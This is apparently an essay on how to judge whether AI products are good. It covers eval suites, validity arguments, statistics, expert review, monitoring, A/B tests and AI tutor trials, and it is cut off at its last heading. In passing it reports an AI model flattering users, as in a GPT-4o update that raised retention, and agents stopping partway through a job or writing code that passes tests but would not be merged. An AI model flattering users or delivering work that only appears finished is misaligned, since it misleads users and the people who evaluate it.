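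Amp's engineers also judge new models by working with them. In Amp's *Episode 8* (2025), a team member named Camden describes putting each new model in charge of the agent to learn its quirks. GPT-5 was "kind of awful" at first because Amp's prompt corrected for the habits of Claude Sonnet. When the prompt told GPT-5 to be succinct, it gave answers of about four words. A score from that first day would have undervalued GPT-5, but engineers using the model could easily see why it was doing badly.

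Camden also found that the best open models of the time handled about four out of five small tasks but none of the large ones, which consist of tens of small steps. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and the agent can't correct its mistakes, it completes ten steps only 11% of the time (0.8^10). A suite of short tasks would have made these models look nearly good enough. A suite of long tasks would also have revealed the problem, but only if someone had already written one.

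The early Claude Code team worked in a similar way. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, the engineer Boris Cherny explains that the product finds code with ordinary search commands instead of a prebuilt index because the simpler method did better "by a lot". When asked which benchmark showed this, he replied that there were some internal ones, "but mostly vibes".

Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* argues for watching live use. Raindrop sells software that monitors AI products, and acknowledges in the article that it has an incentive to hold this view. Teams add failures to the suite after finding them, so in Raindrop's words evals "just become a collection of issues you already know about". It recommends using a suite of about 100 cases to catch known faults, then releasing to a small share of users while the team watches for trouble. Raindrop also uses evals itself, and writes that without them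 it couldn't constantly change its detection methods and keep the live product working.

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation, are the best-known advocates of the other side. In *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, they argued that dogfooding isn't enough for most AI products and that the popular claim that teams don't need evals is misleading. Shankar explained the hostility to evals by saying that "people have done evals badly, so then they didn't trust it anymore" (quoted in Steve, 2026, *Eval Theatre*).

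The smallest workable setup in Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* has no automated tests and relies on personal judgement. After each significant change, one expert who understands the users, a "benevolent dictator", spends 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs. Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric first, because reviewers who are ticking off items can overlook problems that aren't on the list. In one of their examples, an assistant hands refund requests to a human, as the policy requires. A reviewer might not realise how frustrating this is for customers until they have read a few of the conversations.

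Husain and Shankar would then turn the important failures into tests that the team can rerun, while Ball relies on his colleagues to notice if a failure comes back. Ball's approach works best when the builders are also typical users. Steve, a blogger on product management, points out that this is true of coding agents and very few other products: "You do not have doctors dogfooding your clinical tool between patients." The refund shop's developers, similarly, don't regularly ask for refunds. Many of a coding agent's failures are also obvious, because the program doesn't run or the agent wastes everyone's time.

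Flattery is harder to catch this way, because the person being flattered may enjoy it. OpenAI's staff did use ChatGPT, but Lambert suggests that people at leading AI companies often use clever prompts or special versions, so their experience differs from the average user's. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't focused on people seeking deeply personal advice. Monitoring might not have helped either. Raindrop's software checks for signs such as frustration and negative feedback, and a flattered user may show neither. Its customers can define a signal for excessive praise, but only if they think to look for it.

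In practice, relying on evals is compatible with listening to expert testers. Two months after criticising OpenAI for overruling its testers, Willison (2025) called a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and careless ones. Steve cites Kiriti Badam, who has helped build dozens of AI products for businesses, as saying that teams don't have to choose between evals and monitoring.

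By the summer of 2026, a few months after Claude Code's run of regressions, its team was combining all of these methods. Cat Wu, who works on the product, described them in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's staff get new features first, and a feature must reach a set number of active users and keep enough of them before its public release. This requirement again measures approval, so it could favour features that are more enjoyable than helpful. The team also runs a large evaluation suite to check that changes to the prompt don't make the agent worse at coding.

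The team's newer tests come from user complaints, such as Claude Code telling people to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. The team ranks these complaints by priority and writes a test for each in that order. Wu said the team still doesn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt is an improvement, and asked users to speak up about what bothers them.

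## What must be true for a high score to mean that a product is good?

Version B of the refund assistant passed 178 of the shop's 200 test conversations, or 89%. The score alone doesn't show that B is good at handling refunds. That conclusion also depends on other facts, such as whether the test conversations resemble real ones, and on how many failures the shop will accept.

Psychologists can't measure intelligence or anxiety directly, so they score people's answers to questions and argue that the scores reflect the quality they care about. They call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about it. Skill at handling refunds is also a construct, and the shop's suite is one attempt to measure it.

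### Validity as an argument

People often ask whether a test is valid, as though validity were a fixed property like the test's length. The American testing researchers Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked instead whether a particular conclusion from the score is valid. A spelling test may support the conclusion that a child can spell, but not that the child writes well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies this approach to machine-learning benchmarks and condenses it into a formula:

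M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. The scores and assumptions together must imply the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on a false assumption, the argument fails, however high the scores are.

The method has four steps:

1. State the intended conclusion precisely.
2. List the conditions that, together with the score, would make the conclusion follow.
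3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The conditions belong to several kinds of validity, four of which matter to the shop:

- Internal validity means that B's 89% is close to what B would score on an unlimited supply of conversations from the same source. The conversations have to be independent random draws from that source, there have to be enough of them, and the developers must not have tuned B on them.
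- External validity means that B would do about as well on other reasonable tests of refund handling, such as one with different writers or another method of scoring.
- Content validity means that the conversations and grading rules cover what handling refunds involves.
- Consequential validity means that the score reflects the good and harm that would come from using B.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies the steps to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy figures from ImageNet don't carry over to other images, but the rankings of models mostly do. At step 4, the conclusion therefore narrows from how accurate a model is to which of two models is better.

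### Six assumptions behind "B is good"

"Good" is too vague for step 1. A more precise claim is that B can handle the shop's refund requests without supervision and fails few enough customers to be worth using. To get there from 178 passes, the shop has to make six assumptions:

| Assumption | How the shop can check it |
|---|---|
| The test conversations resemble live traffic | Compare them with a random sample of real requests |
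| The graders are right | Have a colleague regrade a sample without seeing the verdicts |
| The tested build is the shipped build | Compare the model, prompt, tools and settings |
| Failures cost about the same | Read the 22 failures and estimate the cost of each |
| Nothing important is missing | Keep looking for omissions, since no test can rule them out |
| 89% is enough | No test can settle this |

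The assumptions about resemblance, grading and the build are matters of fact, while whether 89% is enough is a value judgement. The other two assumptions involve both. The shop can measure how much money a failure loses, but it has to decide how much an insulted customer matters compared with a late refund. It can also check whether any conversation in the suite involves a gift card, but if none does, someone has to judge whether that omission is important.

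An argument that depends on six plausible assumptions can still be weak. If the shop were 90% sure of each one, and they were independent, it would be only 53% sure that all six were true (0.9^6). B might still be good if one of them were false, but the score alone would no longer be enough reason to think so.

### How much 200 conversations can establish

Before looking at the assumptions, the shop should work out how precise the 89% is. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it becomes unreliable as scores approach 100%. A better one, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is

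(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the pass rate, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96. For 178 passes out of 200 it runs from about 84% to 93%.

B's score is above the shop's release threshold of 88%, but the interval extends well below that threshold. If B kept passing 89% of new conversations, the shop would need about 4,000 of them before the lower end of the interval reached 88%. A suite of 200 is therefore of little use for checking whether B meets a threshold this close to its score.

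Even a perfect score leaves room for many failures. Suppose B passed all 200 conversations. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 independent random conversations is (1 − r)^200. Setting this chance to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

A failure rate of up to 1.5% is therefore compatible with the perfect score, at the usual 95% confidence. A rate of 1.5% would mean about 15,000 failures in a million conversations. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of flawless trials. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

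These limits apply to real customers only if the tasks are a random sample of live traffic, but the shop's staff made them up. Suppose 3% of real customers paid partly by gift card, B mishandles all of them, and no test conversation includes a gift card. B could then pass all 200 tasks and still fail 30,000 of every million customers, twice the calculated limit. If B also passed 2,000 made-up tasks without gift cards, the calculated limit would fall to 0.15%, but B would still fail every customer who paid partly by gift card.

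### Do the tasks resemble real use?

One remedy is to build the tasks from real requests. The OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source personal assistants, did this with several partners for *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark it released in November 2026. They started from 10.5 million anonymized requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups, kept the 233 groups that made sense, and wrote a typical scenario for each.

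Developers then built 100 tasks from these scenarios. For each task, they invented a computer workspace with files such as emails, receipts and calendars, and wrote the request and the grading rules. Most tasks had well over a hundred files. Two people checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers checked each finished task.

The subjects of these tasks are more likely to resemble real use than subjects someone simply thought of, but the tasks resemble it less in other ways. Scenarios came only from the largest groups, so unusual requests were left out. Each task counts equally in the score, however many people make that kind of request. The files are invented, and *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) explains that most tasks include a complication, such as outdated records or conflicting information. Real workspaces contain these too, but nobody has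 published how often. Outsiders can't check, because privacy concerns prevent the release of the original requests or statistics about them.

The designers had another aim besides resemblance. "We wanted a good distribution of tasks that gave us good signals," Koc told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*. A task that every model passes gives no signal about which model is better, so a designer has a reason to leave it out, even if thousands of people ask for it every day. The review process included trial runs by two models to gauge difficulty.

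The best model on ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. Suppose that 30% of everyday requests are as hard as ShellBench's tasks and that the model handles 98% of the rest. It would then succeed on about 87% of all requests (0.3 × 62.5 + 0.7 × 98). The 30% is invented, and nobody can convert the 62.5% into a success rate for everyday use without a real figure in its place. The score is better evidence of how models compare on messy tasks with many files.

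The shop is in a stronger position because it has its own records. It can draw 200 refund requests at random from last month, restore each order to its state at the time, and have a colleague decide what should have happened. It can reuse only the customer's opening message, since later messages depended on what the assistant said, so a simulated customer has to write the rest.

A quicker check is to mix 20 test conversations with 20 real ones and ask a colleague to sort them. If the colleague can do it easily, the shop should ask how they told them apart. For example, real customers might ask two things at once or leave out the order number. A visible difference may not affect whether B succeeds, so it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

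### Checking the graders and the build

ShellBench also gives an example of how to check a grader. A language model grades 90 of the 100 tasks, one criterion at a time, and a task passes only if it meets every criterion. Koc and colleagues had people judge a sample of the same decisions without seeing the model's verdicts. The human verdict was clear enough to use in 278 decisions, and the model agreed with it in 250 of those (89.9%).

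People agreed with the grader less often when it had reported a safety failure, such as revealing private information. They confirmed 81 of 84 passes on safety criteria but only 10 of 17 failures. The published share of attempts with a safety failure, 17.1%, may therefore be too high, but 17 verdicts are too few to estimate by how much.

Grading errors on single criteria add up when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all eight of a task's criteria would then pass only 85% of the time (0.98^8). Koc and colleagues compared verdicts on single criteria but not on whole tasks, so their check doesn't show how many tasks the grader got wrong.

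The shop's suite gives a verdict on the whole conversation, so a colleague can check those verdicts directly. Let t be the share of good conversations that the graders pass, f the share of bad ones that they pass, and s the observed score. The true share of good conversations is then

q = (s − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the colleague's sample shows that the graders pass 98% of good conversations and 40% of bad ones. If s is 89%, then q is 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. The shop's estimate of f will be rough, because a suite with a high pass rate contains few bad conversations to check. The shop can improve the estimate by collecting bad replies from older versions, provided the graders find B's mistakes about as hard to spot as those in the older replies.

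The tested build must be the same as the shipped build, because settings that look minor can change a score a lot. Koc and colleagues ran the same models in five agent harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in one harness and 55.4% in another. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% at its lowest effort setting and 66.4% at its highest.

Matching the two builds takes the least work of the six checks. The shop can store the model version, prompt, tools and settings with every score and compare them automatically at release. The comparison should also cover parts that differ by design, such as a test database that answers instantly when the real one doesn't.

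### Which failures matter, and how many are too many

A pass rate counts all failures equally, however serious they are. In a ShellBench task that asks for a restaurant recommendation, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Of the rest, 518 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice. The request had asked for those files, so it was fair to fail those attempts. But a user who only wants somewhere to eat would count about 98% of the attempts as successes, while one who has to justify the expense might accept the 26% pass rate.

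The safety criteria have the same limitation. In another task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion about planning around a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues point out that the number of failures is not a count of children left without care, and that the study has no principled way to measure harm.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives an example from weather forecasting of how a model can score well on average and still make expensive mistakes. GraphCast, a machine-learning model, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several measures in WeatherBench, a standard set of tests. But its forecasts for several days ahead tend to be blurred, because blurring limits its error when the outcome is uncertain. The usual measures also penalise models too little for missing rare events such as storms. An energy company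 that has to prepare for storms could therefore be worse off with the higher-scoring model.

Suppose each of B's failures costs the shop $4 in staff time, so its 11 failures in 100 conversations cost $44. Another version fails only 5 times in 100, so it scores 95% to B's 89%. But one of those failures sends $500 to the wrong person and the other four cost $4 each, for a total of $516.

Even if an evaluation weights every failure by its severity, someone has to decide what is acceptable. Messick (1979) argues in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* that scientific evidence can show whether a test measures what people take it to measure, but whether it is right to use the test for a particular purpose is an ethical question that depends on the likely social consequences.

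Messick counted both the meaning of a score and its use as part of validity, and so does *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that combining them has held the field back because they are incompatible concerns. The shop can use Cizek's separation in a release meeting without settling the terminology. The engineers can defend the claim that B passes about 89% of conversations like these. Whoever is responsible for refunds has to defend letting B issue them, and more test results can't replace that defence.

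Facts can still inform the decision. If the shop's own staff would pass 85% of the same conversations, 89% looks better than it would without that comparison. But staff might notice and correct their mistakes the next day, while B might not. The shop also sets the threshold, but its customers bear some of the harm from B's mistakes, which is a reason to ask them what they would accept.

### How often benchmark designers make the argument

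Most published benchmarks leave part of this argument out. In November 2025, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 specialists answered a fixed set of questions about each paper:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
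| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Compared results with statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned a quality whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness, so defining a quality didn't always settle what it was. More than a quarter of the papers relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of using such data with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers, which are harder for language models.

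The review's percentages are less exact than they look, because one person coded most papers, and agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect) on 46 papers that two people coded. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences, and it can't show whether private product suites are better or worse. But coding errors can't explain why the figure for statistical testing is so far below 100%.

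Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to measure construct validity with statistics. The idea comes from psychology. Two tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test agrees as well with a history quiz as with another mathematics test, there is little reason to think it measures mathematics in particular.

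A standard equation for this is x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of a language model's test scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, L records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted this equation to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 groups of puzzle-like questions. One ability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. It rose with the number of parameters, so Kearns concluded that it was mostly a proxy for model size.

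Kearns then built a version that accounts for size separately and found several distinct abilities, including one that mattered most for simple counting and reading, and another for keeping track of several steps. When Kearns used these abilities to predict scores on a group of questions left out of the analysis, the average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 groups. So the method is promising for finding out whether tests measure separate things, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict better than the existing one. Kearns also notes that the questions are contrived and fall short of real-world situations, a problem that analysing the scores can't fix.

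The shop has far too few versions for this kind of analysis, but it can use the same reasoning. Suppose its model grader scores how clearly the assistant explains a refusal. Those scores should rise and fall with colleagues' ratings of clarity. If they follow the length of the reply more closely, the grader is probably rewarding length.

### Is this standard too high?

A reasonable objection is that no test could meet all these conditions. Nobody can prove that a suite covers everything important, and the shop still has to decide whether to release B. Schools and employers routinely use imperfect tests.

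*Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes validity as "a matter of degree", which new findings can strengthen or weaken, so the objection is wrong to treat it as all or nothing. Under Step 4, the shop can also keep the score and narrow its conclusion. For example, it could claim only that the tested build would pass between 84% and 93% of conversations like the ones its staff write, under its current grading rules. To support this claim, the shop needs a sound sample of such conversations and a build that nobody tuned on them. It doesn't have to show that real customers behave the same way, or that 89% is enough.

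A claim about a narrower subject can be much stronger. Suppose the shop wants to show that B calculates the right refund when a customer paid with a single card and asks in a standard way. It can draw 3,000 such orders at random from its records and calculate the correct refunds with a few lines of code. If B gets all of them right, the shop can say with 95% confidence that B miscalculates no more than about one in 1,000 orders of this kind. Because the sample is random and the grading code is unlikely to make mistakes, the shop no longer needs most of the assumptions behind the broader claim.

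The shop can also change the product so that an assumption becomes true or unnecessary. If B hands every gift-card order to a person, the suite only has to test whether B recognises these orders, not whether it can refund them. If a person approves every refund over $100, B can't send $500 to the wrong customer on its own, and the costs of its failures vary less.

A drawback of narrow claims is that people tend to read them broadly. GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of that skill, but they ask for more clarity when people cite its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Likewise, narrow claims about refund amounts, gift cards and response times don't together show that the shop's customers are well served. The shop also needs evidence from real use.

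The argument needs to be stronger when being wrong would do more harm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) discuss tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. They argue that regulators should require AI developers to publish the assumptions behind these tests and have outside experts review them, and should halt development if the developers can't justify their assumptions. This would be excessive for a refund assistant, because its maker can withdraw it and repay the customers. But a list of assumptions takes only about an hour to write, and the team can use it to see what to recheck when the shop adds a payment method.

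## What evidence from real use can show that a product is good?

A test conversation ends when the assistant says the refund is on its way, so it can't show whether the money arrived on the right card. To find out, the shop needs evidence from people who use the product or depend on its work. Experts can review finished work, the team can monitor the live product, users can rate it, and the team can run A/B tests or longer randomised trials. The methods later in this list tend to get closer to the outcomes people care about, but they also take longer.

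### Expert review of finished work

An expert can judge a whole piece of work and notice faults that nobody wrote a check for. The research organisation METR has twice compared expert judgement with automated tests on code that AI agents wrote for open-source projects. Contributors to these projects submit changes as pull requests, and maintainers, who are responsible for the project, decide whether to merge them.

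In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. Staff estimated that repairs would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the human developers had taken per task.

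Four passing attempts are a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), improved on both points. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the automated tests. The pull requests came from five models and addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code.

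Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automated score and the acceptance rate from 35 points to 24. Even with it, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

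Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, the true figure for a model with 34% acceptance would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, rather than 50%, so METR's adjusted rates may be a little too high.

Maintainers' judgments and test results also gave different pictures of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but acceptance hardly moved, because many changes that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly improved code quality, and the number of passes rose only to 63. A team that watched the test score would have thought the first upgrade mattered more.

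METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their changes after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and newer models may do better. But the comparison shows that a 60% pass rate doesn't mean maintainers will accept 60% of the work.

The refund shop could do the same by giving finished cases to an experienced colleague, mixed with cases that human staff had handled. This is expensive, and even a careful reviewer can't see what happens after the work is done.

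### Watching the product in use

Records of live use can show that people use a product differently from how its designers expected, or hardly use it at all. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that schools in Tennessee offered to students during mathematics practice on the Khan Academy website. Nearly all the students (96%) sent it at least one message, so a dashboard that counted students who had tried the tutor would have looked excellent.

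The detailed records were less encouraging. The median student sent no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and wrote to the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most messages were one- or two-word answers, or clicks on suggested prompts. A suite couldn't have revealed this, because each of its tasks starts with a message that somebody has already written.

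The shop could monitor how often staff reverse a refund and how many customers write again within a week. Both measures would pick up failures that nobody predicted, but neither shows why staff or customers acted as they did. A customer who doesn't write again may be satisfied or may have given up.

A signal can also stay flat while the work it measures changes. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The typical request had grown larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that somebody later undid had not risen.

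By the company's own measure this was a success. But the number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The count of merged requests reflected the speed-up but not these changes in review. He and colleagues take the flat rate of undone changes as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out faults that surface slowly or code that becomes harder to maintain.

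It is also hard to tell from monitoring how much of a change the product caused. The developers chose when to start using AI, and the keenest ones differed from the rest. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to individual use of AI. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at once, and they can't tell from their data whether AI caused it.

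### More output without more benefit

Even a genuine increase in output may do little for the people the output is meant for. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. They measured what happened after developers adopted AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

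| Measure | Cumulative increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

A study of four large app marketplaces found that new apps became more common in 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and prepare a release. In their model, each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before, X, with human effort, L. With equal weights, which are an invented simplification, the standard formula for the output Y is

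Y = (½X^−3 + ½L^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If X and L both start at 1, Y is also 1. If X then rises by 180%, to 2.8, and L stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise Y to 1.26.

The data don't show why the new apps attracted so little use. The apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves. Still, a coding agent's results on its evaluation suite, and even its record of commits, could improve for years without anyone learning whether the resulting programs were worth having. Treating those improvements as evidence of useful programs would be the same mistake as the shop counting closed refund requests and assuming that each customer had been paid.

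### What users say about it

Ratings come from the people the product is for, but only some of them leave one. Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 customers are satisfied with the product, and that 2% of satisfied customers leave a rating compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. The shop gets 18 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so 64% are good. If a new version satisfies 950 customers and they leave ratings at the same rates, the shop gets 19 good ratings and 5 bad ones, so 79% are good. The new version correctly gets a higher share of good ratings, but both shares are below the true satisfaction rates of 90% and 95%, and the difference between them is 15 points instead of 5.

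People can also be wrong about how much a product helps them. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 expert developers, described in Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. The developers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is no obvious reason why better models would make people judge their own speed more accurately.

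A company that asks only about satisfaction can also conclude that a product made no difference when it actually helped. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The students learned more, but their course evaluations and recorded activity stayed the same.

Ratings are most useful when the outcome being measured is the user's opinion. For example, if the shop wants to know whether customers felt they were treated with respect, it has to ask them.

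### What an A/B test adds

An A/B test assigns customers to versions at random, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by luck. If the difference in what they do is too large to be luck, it must come from the version. He and colleagues did not have this random assignment.

The price is time. A real customer meets only one version, so the test can't use pairing to cancel out the difference between easy and hard cases. If a share p of customers does something the shop wants to reduce, and δ is the change it hopes to detect, each version needs about

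n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

customers. Suppose 20% of refund customers contact a member of staff afterwards. Detecting a drop of 3 points takes about 2,800 customers per version, which a shop with 10,000 refunds a month could reach in under three weeks. Detecting a drop of 1 point takes about 25,000 per version, or five months.

The metric also needs as much care as a grader's rule, because both describe what counts as success. The shop counts it as a failure when a customer contacts staff afterwards, so an assistant that stopped mentioning the phone number would score better. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes live experiments on Khanmigo, the tutor used in Tennessee. One change to its prompts cut the rate at which it gave away final answers by 85.5% and made it respond faster. Those are useful improvements, but neither measure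 depends on whether a student has learned anything.

Short tests can miss harm that appears later, and may even count it as a benefit. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm, but the unrestricted version would have scored higher in an A/B test that counted solved problems. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule that kept students practising an exercise until they had mastered it raised the number who got three answers right in a row, but did not by itself improve what they remembered later.

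Many companies measure retention, the share of users who come back. It is easy to record and matters to the business, but it can rise without any benefit to users. For example, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update brought people back more often, and an assistant that resolves only half of each request will bring customers back for the rest. Retention can also fall because a product works, since a student who has understood fractions may stop needing a tutor. To detect effects that take longer to appear, the shop could keep a small random group of customers on the old version for several months and compare their complaints and later purchases with those of customers on the new one, though the group on the old version would have to wait for any improvement.

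### Two trials of AI tutors

A randomised trial can show whether a product is better than having no assistant, if it compares people who get the product with people who carry on as before and measures an outcome that matters for its own sake. An A/B test between two versions can't show this, because everyone in it gets an assistant. Two recent trials in education report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

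| Trial | How students got the tutor | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Teachers used it in half of mathematics lessons | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Tennessee, 2 years | One click away during regular practice | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year on a mathematics test |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Within each school and grade, the trial randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Google's Gemini. Students shared a device in pairs, and teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion at the end. The interval for the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. Students who started stronger gained more. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and paid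 an outside firm to write and run the tests.

The Tennessee trial assigned whole grades in 18 schools to either Khan Academy with Khanmigo or their usual remedial lessons, many of which also included practice software. The gains were similar to those earlier research had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Students seldom wrote to Khanmigo, so Oreopoulos and Low think the practice itself probably produced most of the gains.

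In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers "to anchor on" a different figure from the same trial, 0.14, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The smaller figures cover everyone in the assigned grades who entered the remedial programme, including students who later improved enough to leave it. Neither the larger figure nor the smaller ones isolate the tutor's effect. The larger figure is a fair estimate for a student who stays all year, but a school district deciding whether to adopt the programme should plan around the smaller ones.

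The table does not show which tutor is better, because the students, lessons, measures and comparison groups all differed. The interval for Sierra Leone is also wide enough to include the Tennessee result.

### What a suite of tutoring tasks could have predicted

A tutoring suite might check that the mathematics is right, that the tutor asks guiding questions and that it doesn't give away the answer. Gemini would probably have done well on these checks in Sierra Leone, where 76% of its messages in the recorded conversations asked a guiding question and 2% gave a direct solution. Khanmigo's designers also built it to ask questions and withhold answers. Results from such a suite would have given little reason to expect one programme's estimated effect to be at least three times the other's.

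Much of the difference may come from how students came to use the tutor. In Sierra Leone a teacher put it into the lesson, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee each student had to decide to ask for help. To take an invented figure, suppose a tutor would raise learning by 0.3 standard deviations if students consulted it in every session in which they made mistakes, and that the benefit is proportional to use. If they consulted it in only 17% of those sessions, the gain would fall to about 0.05. An excellent tutor can therefore have a small effect if students seldom use it.

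*StudentBench* (2026) scores AI tutors by how much real students learn. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. A school could use such a benchmark to choose a tutor that teaches well when students use it. But every participant in the AI group had a tutoring session, so the benchmark can't show how many students would have opened the tutor on their own.

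A suite could have helped with the harm that Bastani and colleagues found, because giving away answers is easy to test for and unrestricted GPT-4 would have failed. But a designer needs a reason to count a full, correct answer as a failure, and until a trial measures later learning, that reason is only a theory about teaching. A team can therefore use trials to decide which tests to include in its suite.

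### When the version changes before the result arrives

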